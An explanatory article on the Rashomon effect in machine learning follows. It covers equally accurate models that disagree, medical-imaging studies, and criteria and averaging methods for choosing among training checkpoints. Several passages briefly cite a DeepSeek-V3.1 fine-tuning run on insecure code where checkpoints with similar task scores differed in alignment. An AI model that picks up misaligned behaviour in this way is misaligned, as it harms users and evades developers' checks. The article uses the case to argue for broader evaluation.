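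The size of a pool's near-optimal set measures how tightly the accuracies cluster, not how many distinct good models exist. If every run produced the same network, all 100 would be near-optimal and ambiguity would be zero. A larger set therefore need not show more disagreement when the pools come from different sources of randomness. Within a single pool, though, raising the tolerance can only add models, so ambiguity can never fall.

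Some of the test sets are also too small to support the smallest tolerances. The digits task has 1,124 test images, so a tolerance of 0.1 points is about one image.

On CIFAR-10, ambiguity reached about 50%, although the networks were about 86% accurate. Apicella and colleagues count an image as ambiguous if any two networks in the set disagree about it, so ambiguity tends to rise with the number of networks. Any two of these networks can disagree on at most about 28% of images, because each is wrong on only about 14%. If each of 100 networks independently gave an unusual answer on 1% of images, two of them would disagree on about 2%, but ambiguity would be about 63%. This makes ambiguity hard to compare between sets of different sizes, a problem that a pairwise disagreement rate does not have.

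Two networks can also give the same answer for different reasons. The study compared pairs of near-optimal networks that predicted the same class for the same input. It used four methods to score how much each input feature contributed to a prediction, then measured what share of the highest-scoring features the two networks had in common. The overlap was generally lowest when the initial weights varied, most clearly on the non-image tasks.

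These scores are indirect evidence of how a network reaches its answer, and different scoring methods can give different results for the same network. The comparison between image and non-image tasks is also inconclusive, because the researchers used a different type of network for each. The results do show that two models can make the same predictions while relying on different features, which matters to anyone who uses one model to explain a decision.

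### Fifty networks for each medical task

*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) replaces the fixed tolerance with a statistical criterion. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues trained 1,500 networks on five kinds of medical images: abdominal scans, blood cells, breast ultrasounds, retinal scans and chest X-rays. The main experiment used 50 networks for each of 20 combinations of data set and architecture. All started from weights trained on ordinary photographs, and the 50 in each group differed only in the random initial weights of the last layer.

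The researchers treated a network as indistinguishable from the best in its group if the 95% confidence intervals for the two networks' error rates overlapped. By this rule, only two of the 1,000 networks in the main experiment were distinguishable from the best.

Lockfisch and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is lenient. The breast ultrasound data include only 78 validation images, and under the rule a network with 16 errors counts as equal to one with 4. McNemar's test would distinguish these two networks with a p-value of at most about 0.01, whichever images each got wrong.

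They also ran McNemar's test, which distinguished many more networks. On the 8,825 test images of abdominal scans, only 6 of the other 49 ConvNeXt networks were indistinguishable from the best. This comparison exaggerates the differences, because the best network's lead is partly luck. When the researchers instead compared the networks with the first one they had trained, 16 of the 49 differed significantly. If all the networks were equally accurate, only two or three would do so on average. Some of these "equally valid" models therefore probably do differ in accuracy, by amounts that the overlap rule cannot detect.

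Networks that did well on the validation images often did badly on the test images, and the network used to tune the step size did not stand out on either set. Small samples explain part of the mismatch between validation and test scores. The breast ultrasound data have only 156 test images, and accuracies in one group of 50 networks differed by up to 16 percentage points.

Noise is probably not the whole explanation. On the retinal scans, the best networks misclassified about 2% of the 10,832 validation images but 6% to 12% of the 1,000 test images. The two sets probably contain different kinds of images, in which case even a very large validation set could rank the networks wrongly.

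The share of test images on which the 50 networks in a group did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one group trained on blood cells to 50% for one trained on breast ultrasounds. Two randomly chosen networks from the ultrasound group disagreed on about 11% of images. A patient whose image is in the disputed half could receive a different diagnosis under another seed, but for many of these patients nearly all the networks agree.

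Larger networks disagreed with one another less when they were also more accurate. On retinal scans, moving from a network with 5.3 million weights to one with 19.5 million raised average accuracy from 86.7% to 91.1%, and the share of images on which all 50 networks agreed rose by about 10 percentage points. On chest X-rays, accuracy and the share of images with full agreement hardly changed, although the larger networks disagreed about different images than the smaller ones did.

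Lockfisch and colleagues also tested groups of two, five and ten networks that give a diagnosis only when all members agree and otherwise refer the case to a doctor. Two such groups usually contradicted each other less often than two single networks did, and their diagnoses were more accurate, but they referred more cases to a doctor. Requiring agreement also can't catch errors that every network makes, and the researchers found such errors in the chest X-rays.

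## Which checkpoints of one run are equally acceptable

Once the validation score has levelled off, a developer may seem free to keep any later checkpoint. Two premises support this view:

1. Models whose loss on held-out data is within a stated tolerance of the best are equally good.
2. All the checkpoints on a plateau are within that tolerance.

If both are true, the developer can keep the earliest checkpoint to save computing time, or the last to avoid having to choose. But this holds only if the checkpoints are equally good for everything people will use the model for, and a held-out loss measures only average performance on one kind of data.

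### Equal scores and unequal behaviour

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with similar scores on held-out data from the same source as the training data. If those models behave differently on other data, developers can't tell from the score how their model will behave there.

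Researchers trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with different random seeds. Accuracy on ordinary validation images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of the images, accuracy averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A network's accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on altered ones. The wide spread on pixelated images suggests that the failures did not come only from something missing in the training data, since that should have made all 50 networks fail to a similar degree.

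Medical and language models varied in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect eye disease in retinal photographs. Two had nearly identical calibration on every camera type in the training data but clearly different calibration on a new type. The 2019 paper *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* tested copies of the language model BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Copies with similar scores on the standard test ranged from 5% to 55% accuracy on pairs that share their words but not their meaning, where guessing gives 50%.

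These studies varied the random seed, and separate runs usually differ more than checkpoints of one run do. But the first premise can also fail within a single run, as it did when DeepSeek-V3.1 was fine-tuned on insecure code.

### Is the plateau flat?

Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, tested the second premise by scoring checkpoints of seven language models, with 150 million to 13 billion weights, on nine kinds of task. In every category except translation, the largest model's scores kept rising and falling until the end of pre-training. Larger models were not consistently steadier.

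Over the last fifth of the largest model's checkpoints, the standard deviation was 0.6 percentage points for the average score across all tasks, but 2.9 points for the multiple-choice score. If about 100 checkpoints had independent, normally distributed scores with these spreads, about 80% of them would be within two points of the best score on the overall average, but only about 3% on multiple choice. Whether the plateau satisfies the second premise therefore depends on which score the developer uses.

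The scores swing because the model kept switching between right and wrong answers on many individual questions, long after the early part of training. Part of the variation is therefore probably luck on borderline questions, as in the fine-tuning runs where the best checkpoint's lead almost vanished on fresh questions. The models' true quality may be steadier than their scores, but the choice of checkpoint still changes the answers.

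### How much variety one path contains

Even hundreds of checkpoints from one plateau cover only a small part of the set of near-optimal models. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) compared image classifiers within and between training runs. Checkpoints from one run made largely the same predictions, even when their weights were far apart. Networks from different random starts had nearly perpendicular weights and disagreed on many more images, although they were similarly accurate.

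The researchers also generated new networks near a trained one in four ways, such as moving its weights in random directions or sampling from a distribution fitted to its recent weights. None matched a fresh training run at producing networks that were both accurate and different from the original. The gap was larger on harder tasks and with more powerful networks.

The number of near-optimal checkpoints on a path depends mostly on how often the developer saved checkpoints. Saving twice as often doubles the number without adding a new kind of model.

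### Five criteria on three difficult pairs

Five criteria for calling two checkpoints equal can be compared on three pairs:

- **Double-descent pair:** the two regression models on either side of the error hump, at stopping times 1 and 10, which have almost the same error but different predictions.
- **Insecure-code pair:** DeepSeek-V3.1 at step 8 and at the end of its fine-tuning, with nearly the same task score but different alignment.
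- **Neighbouring pair:** two successive late checkpoints of the 13-billion-weight model that Nishida and colleagues studied, which most developers would treat as equivalent.

The simplest criterion is that the loss falls within a tolerance. It needs one evaluation per checkpoint, but all three pairs meet it if the loss covers only the original task. A tighter tolerance doesn't solve this, because two quite different models can have exactly equal errors. In the double-descent example, the error curve passes through the same values on both sides of its hump.

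The second criterion, no detectable difference in a paired test, uses the same evaluations but is too lenient on small samples. The stricter version, which requires the whole 95% interval for the difference to lie within the tolerance, needs relatively few test cases for neighbouring checkpoints. Estimating the difference to within one percentage point takes about 3,800 cases if two checkpoints disagree on 10% of them, but about 770 if they disagree on 2%.

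A paired test can also mislead when a developer compares each checkpoint only with the one before it. If accuracy falls by 0.3 points at each checkpoint, a test on 1,000 cases will rarely detect the change between neighbours, but after ten checkpoints the model is three points worse. Comparing every checkpoint with one fixed reference avoids this problem. Both versions compare only average scores, so, like a tolerance, they can treat the double-descent and insecure-code pairs as equally acceptable.

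The third criterion is that the two checkpoints agree case by case, which a developer can check on unlabelled inputs from real use. The double-descent pair fails this test. Whether the insecure-code pair fails depends on the prompts, because the two models could write similar code and still differ on other subjects. The neighbouring pair may also fail, since individual answers keep changing. Agreement is therefore too strict as a test of quality, but it measures how many cases the choice of checkpoint affects.

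Agreement on one kind of data also doesn't guarantee agreement on another. D'Amour and colleagues found that pairs of their ResNet-50 networks disagreed on 25% of ordinary photographs from 113 classes and on 51% of photographs of the same classes in less typical settings.

The fourth criterion is equal behaviour after a change of data or further training. It can detect the insecure-code problem, and it separates the OLMo-1B checkpoints whose ranking reversed after fine-tuning. For the double-descent pair, the result depends on the change. If new data double the variance of the weak direction, the models stopped at times 1 and 10 have errors of 2.30 and 2.15. If new data halve that variance, the errors are 0.83 and 0.91, so the earlier model is better. After 5 more units of training, the errors are 1.39 and 1.25, but after 100 more they are both about 0.83.

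This criterion takes the most work, because it needs new test data or a fine-tuning run for each checkpoint. It also misses any difference that the chosen tests don't cover. Among the 50 ResNet-50 networks, accuracy under one kind of image corruption barely predicted accuracy under another.

### A straight line between the weights

The fifth criterion is a straight line of low loss between two sets of weights. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measured the error rate E at 30 evenly spaced points on such a line. The barrier between weights θ₁ and θ₂ is

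max_α E(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − ½(E(θ₁) + E(θ₂)), with α between 0 and 1.

They treated two networks as linearly connected if the barrier was below 2 percentage points.

"Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" tested when training settles into one connected region. It copied a network partway through training, finished the two copies with different random data orders, and measured error along the straight line between their final weights. When the copies were made at the start, only the smallest network showed no significant rise in error along the line. For the others, error rose to the level of random guessing. Copies of a 20-layer residual network made after 3% of training ended up connected, as did copies of ResNet-50 made after 20%. Later copies had fewer training steps left, but this did not explain the result, since training the copies for the full number of steps gave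 the same result in the two networks checked.

Late checkpoints of a single run have even more of their training in common. In *How Good is a Single Basin?*, Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024) saved five checkpoints of a network during extended training with a constant step size and mixed their weights in random proportions. The mixtures were 1.5 to 3.3 points more accurate than the average checkpoint. Mixing five separately trained networks lowered accuracy by 54 to 72 points.

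The straight-line criterion accepts most late checkpoints of one run. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that linear connectivity typically requires shared early training or a rearrangement of the hidden units. Checkpoints of one run share their early training, so meeting the criterion is weak evidence that they behave similarly.

Failing the test is more informative, because a loss barrier can separate models that use different strategies. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied copies of BERT trained on the same sentence task with different seeds. The copies formed two clusters. Loss stayed low on the straight lines between models in the same cluster but rose on the lines between clusters. Models in one cluster relied on shared words, while those in the other were more sensitive to grammar. During fine-tuning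 on a second task, models near the boundary sometimes drifted into the larger cluster, but models near a cluster's centre moved further from the other cluster. Some runs can therefore change strategy during training.

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, treat two models' mechanisms as similar if the same changes to the input leave their predictions unchanged, and conclude that a lack of linear connectivity implies different mechanisms. But linear connectivity doesn't imply similar mechanisms. In linear regression the loss is convex, so there is no barrier on the straight line between any two models, including the double-descent pair.

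A barrier can even separate two models that compute the same function, unless one first corrects for symmetries in the weights. For example, a network that multiplies its input by two weights gives the same output with weights of 0.1 and 10 as with 10 and 0.1, but halfway between, both weights are 5.05 and the output is about 25 times as large. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) derives further cases where linear connectivity fails.

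| Criterion | Double-descent pair | Insecure-code pair | Neighbouring pair | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss within a tolerance | Accepts | Accepts if only the task counts | Usually accepts | One evaluation per checkpoint |
| No detectable difference | Accepts unless the sample is very large | Accepts if only the task counts | Usually accepts | The same, but often thousands of cases |
| Agreement case by case | Rejects | Depends on the prompts | May reject | Predictions without labels |
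| Equal after a change | Depends on the change | Rejects if the tests cover alignment | Depends on the test | New test data or further training |
| Straight line of low loss | Accepts | Unknown | Probably accepts | About 1,300 evaluations for ten checkpoints |

None of the five criteria is enough on its own to justify choosing freely among checkpoints. A more defensible rule accepts a checkpoint if, on every measure that matters for its use, the whole uncertainty interval for its difference from a fixed reference lies within a stated tolerance. If the developer plans to fine-tune the model, the measures should include performance after fine-tuning. Agreement between the accepted checkpoints then shows how many individual answers still depend on the choice, and linear connectivity helps to decide whether their weights can safely be averaged.

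### Choosing by a second criterion

A second criterion can break a tie with little loss on the first, because every candidate is already within the first criterion's tolerance. Shi and Chen (2026), in *Paritok-4B*, describe such a choice for a 4-billion-weight model that shortens the text coding agents send to a larger model. They compared the last five checkpoints, from steps 1,800 to 2,538, on 100 pieces of code from unfamiliar projects.

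The checkpoints agreed with the teacher model on whether to keep or drop a piece of text in 47% to 50% of cases, and they shortened the text to between 22% and 25% of its original length. Step 2,200 was slightly ahead overall, but Shi and Chen released step 2,000 because it was the only one that passed all four tests on real workloads. They also distrusted the last checkpoint, which in one test compressed the most important text more than less important text, the opposite of what it was designed to do.

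The scores could not have determined which checkpoint to choose, since the 95% interval for step 2,000's agreement with the teacher ran from 39% to 59%. But four tests are also weak evidence. If five equally good checkpoints each had an independent 70% chance of passing each test, exactly one would pass all four about 40% of the time.

The last checkpoint's fault may also have come from the training data. In the teacher's examples, the most important text was already compressed slightly more than text at the next level (to 38% of its original length, against 41%), and the last checkpoint imitated the teacher's wording most closely. A stronger procedure would set the second criterion in advance and test the chosen checkpoint again on new workloads.

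### Averaging the weights

Instead of choosing one checkpoint, a developer can average the weights of several, which gives a single model that costs no more to run. Near a minimum, the loss is roughly quadratic, with a matrix H of second derivatives. For checkpoints θᵢ with average θ̄,

average loss of the checkpoints − loss of θ̄ = ½ × average of (θᵢ − θ̄)ᵀH(θᵢ − θ̄).

The right-hand side is never negative at a minimum, so the averaged model's loss is no higher than the average loss of the checkpoints. For example, suppose a model has a single weight θ and its loss is θ²/2. Checkpoints at 1 and −0.6 have losses of 0.50 and 0.18, while their average, 0.2, has a loss of 0.02. Averaging checkpoints at 0.9 and 1.1 gains almost nothing, because both are on the same side of the minimum.

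Nishida and colleagues averaged up to 20 neighbouring checkpoints of their largest model. With one of the wider windows, the overall score rose from 0.477 to 0.483 and its standard deviation fell from 0.006 to 0.004. They explain the smaller fluctuations by treating the score as linear in the weights over short distances. This approximation does not explain the higher average, which probably comes from curvature.

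Simple averages of checkpoints seem to be enough. *Extra-Merge* reports that equal weighting gave a lower and steadier validation loss in pre-training than exponentially decaying weights. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) averaged the last four checkpoints of a run on long documents, at five different spacings. On one measure of perplexity, the gain over the unaveraged model was about ten times as large as the differences between spacings. More elaborate merging methods did worse, which the paper attributes to the strong correlation between checkpoints of one run.

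Averaging checkpoints can also lower accuracy. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *Checkpoint Ensembles*, averaged the weights of each run's best checkpoints. Compared with keeping the single checkpoint with the best validation result, this raised accuracy by 0.2 to 0.5 points on news articles but lowered it by 0.8 to 1.8 points on CIFAR-10. Their runs covered a wide range of step sizes, and large steps may have carried some networks between regions separated by a loss barrier. The average is also a new model, so the developer has to repeat any behavioural tests on it.

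Huang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Soup*, explain what averaging within one run can't remove. Let V be the part of the excess loss that comes from fluctuations along a run and U the part that comes from deviations that persist throughout it. Averaging K checkpoints from each of N similar, independent runs leaves

V/(NK′) + U/N,

plus an error that all the runs share. The effective number of checkpoints, K′, equals K if the fluctuations are unrelated and is smaller if they are positively correlated. If V and U are both 1 and K′ = K, averaging 12 checkpoints of one run leaves 1.08, while averaging six from each of two runs leaves 0.58.

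They tested this on a language model with 7.9 billion weights in mid-training, a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning. Averaging six checkpoints from each of two runs gave a better model than averaging 12 from one run, but the two runs took twice as much computing because they were equally long. When the total number of training tokens was the same, the multi-run average scored 68.72% across the benchmarks and the best single-run average scored 68.55%. After identical fine-tuning, the scores were 61.39% and 61.11%.

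Those gains are small, and part of them could be luck, because each score is the best of several configurations and the paper gives no intervals. Selection still mattered within the full-length runs, where averaging the best few checkpoints of each run gave 68.96%, compared with 68.60% for averaging all of them.

### Combining predictions and flagging disagreement

A developer can also keep several checkpoints and average their predictions or let them vote. This works even when a barrier separates their weights, but each prediction requires running all of them. Lion and colleagues compared groups of five 20-layer residual networks trained with the same total compute. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The branches share early training and then continue with different data orders.

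| Images | One network | Five checkpoints of one run | Five branches | Five separate runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.0 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 94.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.4 | 75.0 | 75.9 | 78.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 55.4 | 58.4 | 59.8 | 62.9 |

Checkpoints of one run gave about 70% of the gain from separate runs on CIFAR-10, but only 30% to 40% on the two harder tasks. Chen and colleagues found that checkpoint predictions captured roughly half of the gain from separate runs on CIFAR-10 and 60% on news articles, and required training one network instead of five.

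The connected region may contain more variety than ordinary training finds. Lion and colleagues trained connected networks to imitate separately trained ones, which closed much of the gap between the two. But they had to train the separate networks first, so this method doesn't reduce the computation needed to get variety.

For language models, Nishida and colleagues found that voting made individual answers more stable than averaging weights did, while averaging raised the scores more. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) combined policies, which are rules for choosing actions, from a near-optimal set and found that the combinations were more robust to changed conditions than single policies were. This is indirect evidence about checkpoints, which are usually more alike than those policies.

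Finally, a developer can use disagreement to flag uncertain cases, as Apicella and colleagues recommend. In several of their data sets, a small group of cases accounted for most of the disagreement, though on images it was spread more widely.

Flagging the questions on which two models disagree misses the errors they share. Suppose each model answers 10% of yes-or-no questions wrongly. If two checkpoints from one run share nine tenths of their errors, they disagree on 2% of questions, and the flags catch only a tenth of each model's errors. If two models from separate runs share half their errors, they disagree on 10% of questions, and the flags catch half of each model's errors.

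*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on models that replace engineering simulations, notes that ensembles with highly correlated members give narrow uncertainty estimates even when their shared prediction is wrong. *Cross-Model Agreement as a Deployment-Time Reliability Signal for Automatic Polyp Segmentation* (2026) adds that separately trained networks with the same architecture may still fail on the same inputs, and instead compares the main model with one independently trained referee model. For a developer with only one run, disagreement between checkpoints is a warning sign that takes little compute to obtain, but agreement between them is weak evidence that an answer is right.
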